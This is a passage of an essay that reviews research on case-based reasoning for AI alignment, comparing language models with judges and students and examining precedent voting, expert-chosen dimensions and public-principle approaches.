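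The precedent had no statistically significant effect on the judges, but they were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported this and in roughly three-quarters when it didn't, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. GPT-4o and the judges differed most over the sympathetic defendant when precedent supported his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time, but only about 40% of the judges did. In this respect GPT-4o resembled the 91 law students who had also taken part.

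This is good evidence that the model could apply a precedent, but it isn't much evidence of casuistry. The precedents set a general rule about what the crime of aiding and abetting requires, and GPT-4o could apply that rule without comparing the facts of the two cases. The law had also largely settled which features were relevant. Posner and Saran accept that even here a judge might take remorse as a sign of what the defendant had intended. In ethics, people often disagree about whether someone's later remorse matters.

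Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take this into account. It often mentioned the defendant's good conduct and then dismissed it. The instruction weakened the effect of precedent without creating an effect of sympathy. So even a written instruction about what is relevant may not have the effect a casuist intends.

Twelve of fourteen further tests, with different settings and later models up to Gemini 3 Pro, also gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy had no clear effect in most of them, but it swayed Llama 4 Scout and, at one setting, GPT-4.1. Posner and Saran suggest the earlier models missed the subtle signs of sympathy because they read summaries of the longest documents. This explanation is doubtful, since the signs appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, and GPT-4o had received both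 in full.

None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their explanations, although it seems to have influenced many of them. Similarly, a worker who writes "the earlier case doesn't apply because the facts differ" may be giving a respectable reason for a judgement that had another cause, so a supervisor who reads the explanation could miss that cause.

### Voting on which cases apply

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, built a system that comes closer to a tree of workers. It first finds the 15 past cases whose wording is closest in meaning to the new one. A person or a language model then judges whether each one should count as a precedent. The new case gets the most common decision among the chosen precedents, and the most similar case breaks any tie.

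Chen and Zhang tried this on comments from three Reddit communities, where the task was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed each comment, and on social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. They compared it with giving people or a model the written guidelines. In four of the five groups, using past cases was significantly more accurate, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for GPT-4 Turbo.

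The people also gave their own decision after reading all 15 cases, and could depart from the precedents they had chosen. In the same four groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the guidelines. Counting the chosen precedents worked better than letting the person who had read them decide, though a particularist might have expected the reverse. Counting had an advantage because the aim was to match the group's past decisions, and the precedents were themselves past decisions of the group. A free decision can reflect the reader's personal view, which could be morally better and still count as a mistake.

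The fifth group was a community where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. In this group, the free decisions beat the guidelines by 20 points, and the vote brought no significant improvement. Participants were deciding whether to remove comments, not who had behaved badly, so the result does not show that moral cases need holistic judgement. Chen and Zhang think the community's tolerance of ambiguous comments may explain the result. It could also be due to chance, since there were only 35 Reddit participants across the three communities.

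Each of the system's 15 small questions still contains most of the difficulty of moral comparison. A past case counts as a precedent if it is similar enough to support the same decision, and the model can't judge that without already having some view of what the new case deserves. The model also sees the past decision before it says whether the case is relevant, so it could decide that a comment should be removed and then pick the past cases in which moderators removed one. When the 15 cases include both removals and decisions to keep a comment, the choice of precedents can determine the result.

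Hiding the past decisions until the worker had chosen would make this harder. But it would also make choosing harder, because a similarity can matter for one decision and not for another. For example, if a moderator removed a comment for advertising, a worker who didn't know that might think the comment's rude tone was the important feature.

### Choosing the dimensions in advance

In *Case Repositories*, a team that included Chen and Zhang relied on experts for much of the judgement about relevance. Twenty legal experts discussed, in six online workshops, how an AI system should answer requests for legal advice. The team had collected 33 such requests. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy the company should follow.

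The experts named "key dimensions" that affect which kinds of answer are appropriate. For the game company, these included where it operates, what data it collects and whether any of its users are children. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the question that changed one dimension at a time. In one version the advertisers collected no data, and in another they collected data and shared it with the company. The plan was for members of the public to rate five kinds of answer to each version, from a warning that the question breaks the rules to detailed advice with specific facts.

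The team links its method to casuistry, citing Jonsen, and the key dimensions resemble the topics casuists use to examine a case. But changing one dimension at a time risks the additive fallacy, since selling data may matter much more when some users are children. The game company's question has five key dimensions, so testing three versions of each would produce 15 new questions to rate, and testing every combination would produce 3⁵ = 243. If all 33 original questions had five dimensions, the totals would be 495 and 8,019. A large tree of workers could rate 8,019 questions, but the experts would still have to think of the right dimensions first.

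In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Nicholas Caputo objects that the method can find relevant dimensions only by asking the experts, whose outlook may differ from the public's. A model that studies versions of a case in which the user's age varies may learn that age matters and at what point, but only because an expert had already picked age. To discover the dimensions for itself, the model could need cases that cover almost every possibility, which Caputo considers impractical. He wrote most of the essay before he began working with the team.

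Caputo proposes starting with principles that members of the public choose, such as fairness. A language model would write examples of each principle in different situations, and people would say whether each example fit the principle and explain why. When people who started from different principles gave the same answer, the model could treat it as one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements. Caputo also suggests using formal measures of similarity, such as Tversky's, to clarify which similarities a comparison depends on.

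This would give the public more say, and people could judge each example as a whole without scoring its features. But the language model would choose what to vary in the examples. If it never wrote one in which the person treated unfairly had agreed to the arrangement, nobody would get to say whether agreement matters. People could add their own examples, and *Case Repositories* already lets them edit the generated cases. Tversky's formula has a similar problem, because somebody has to supply its features and weights.

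The model also has to decide which stored cases a new question resembles and what follows from them. *Case Repositories* describes it as an advantage that different models could use the same collection. Yet in Yao and colleagues' experiment, changing the decisions on the same past requests moved DeepSeek strongly towards those decisions and Sol slightly away from them. Two companies could therefore adopt the same settled cases, with the same verdicts and public support, and their models could still give opposite answers to a new question.
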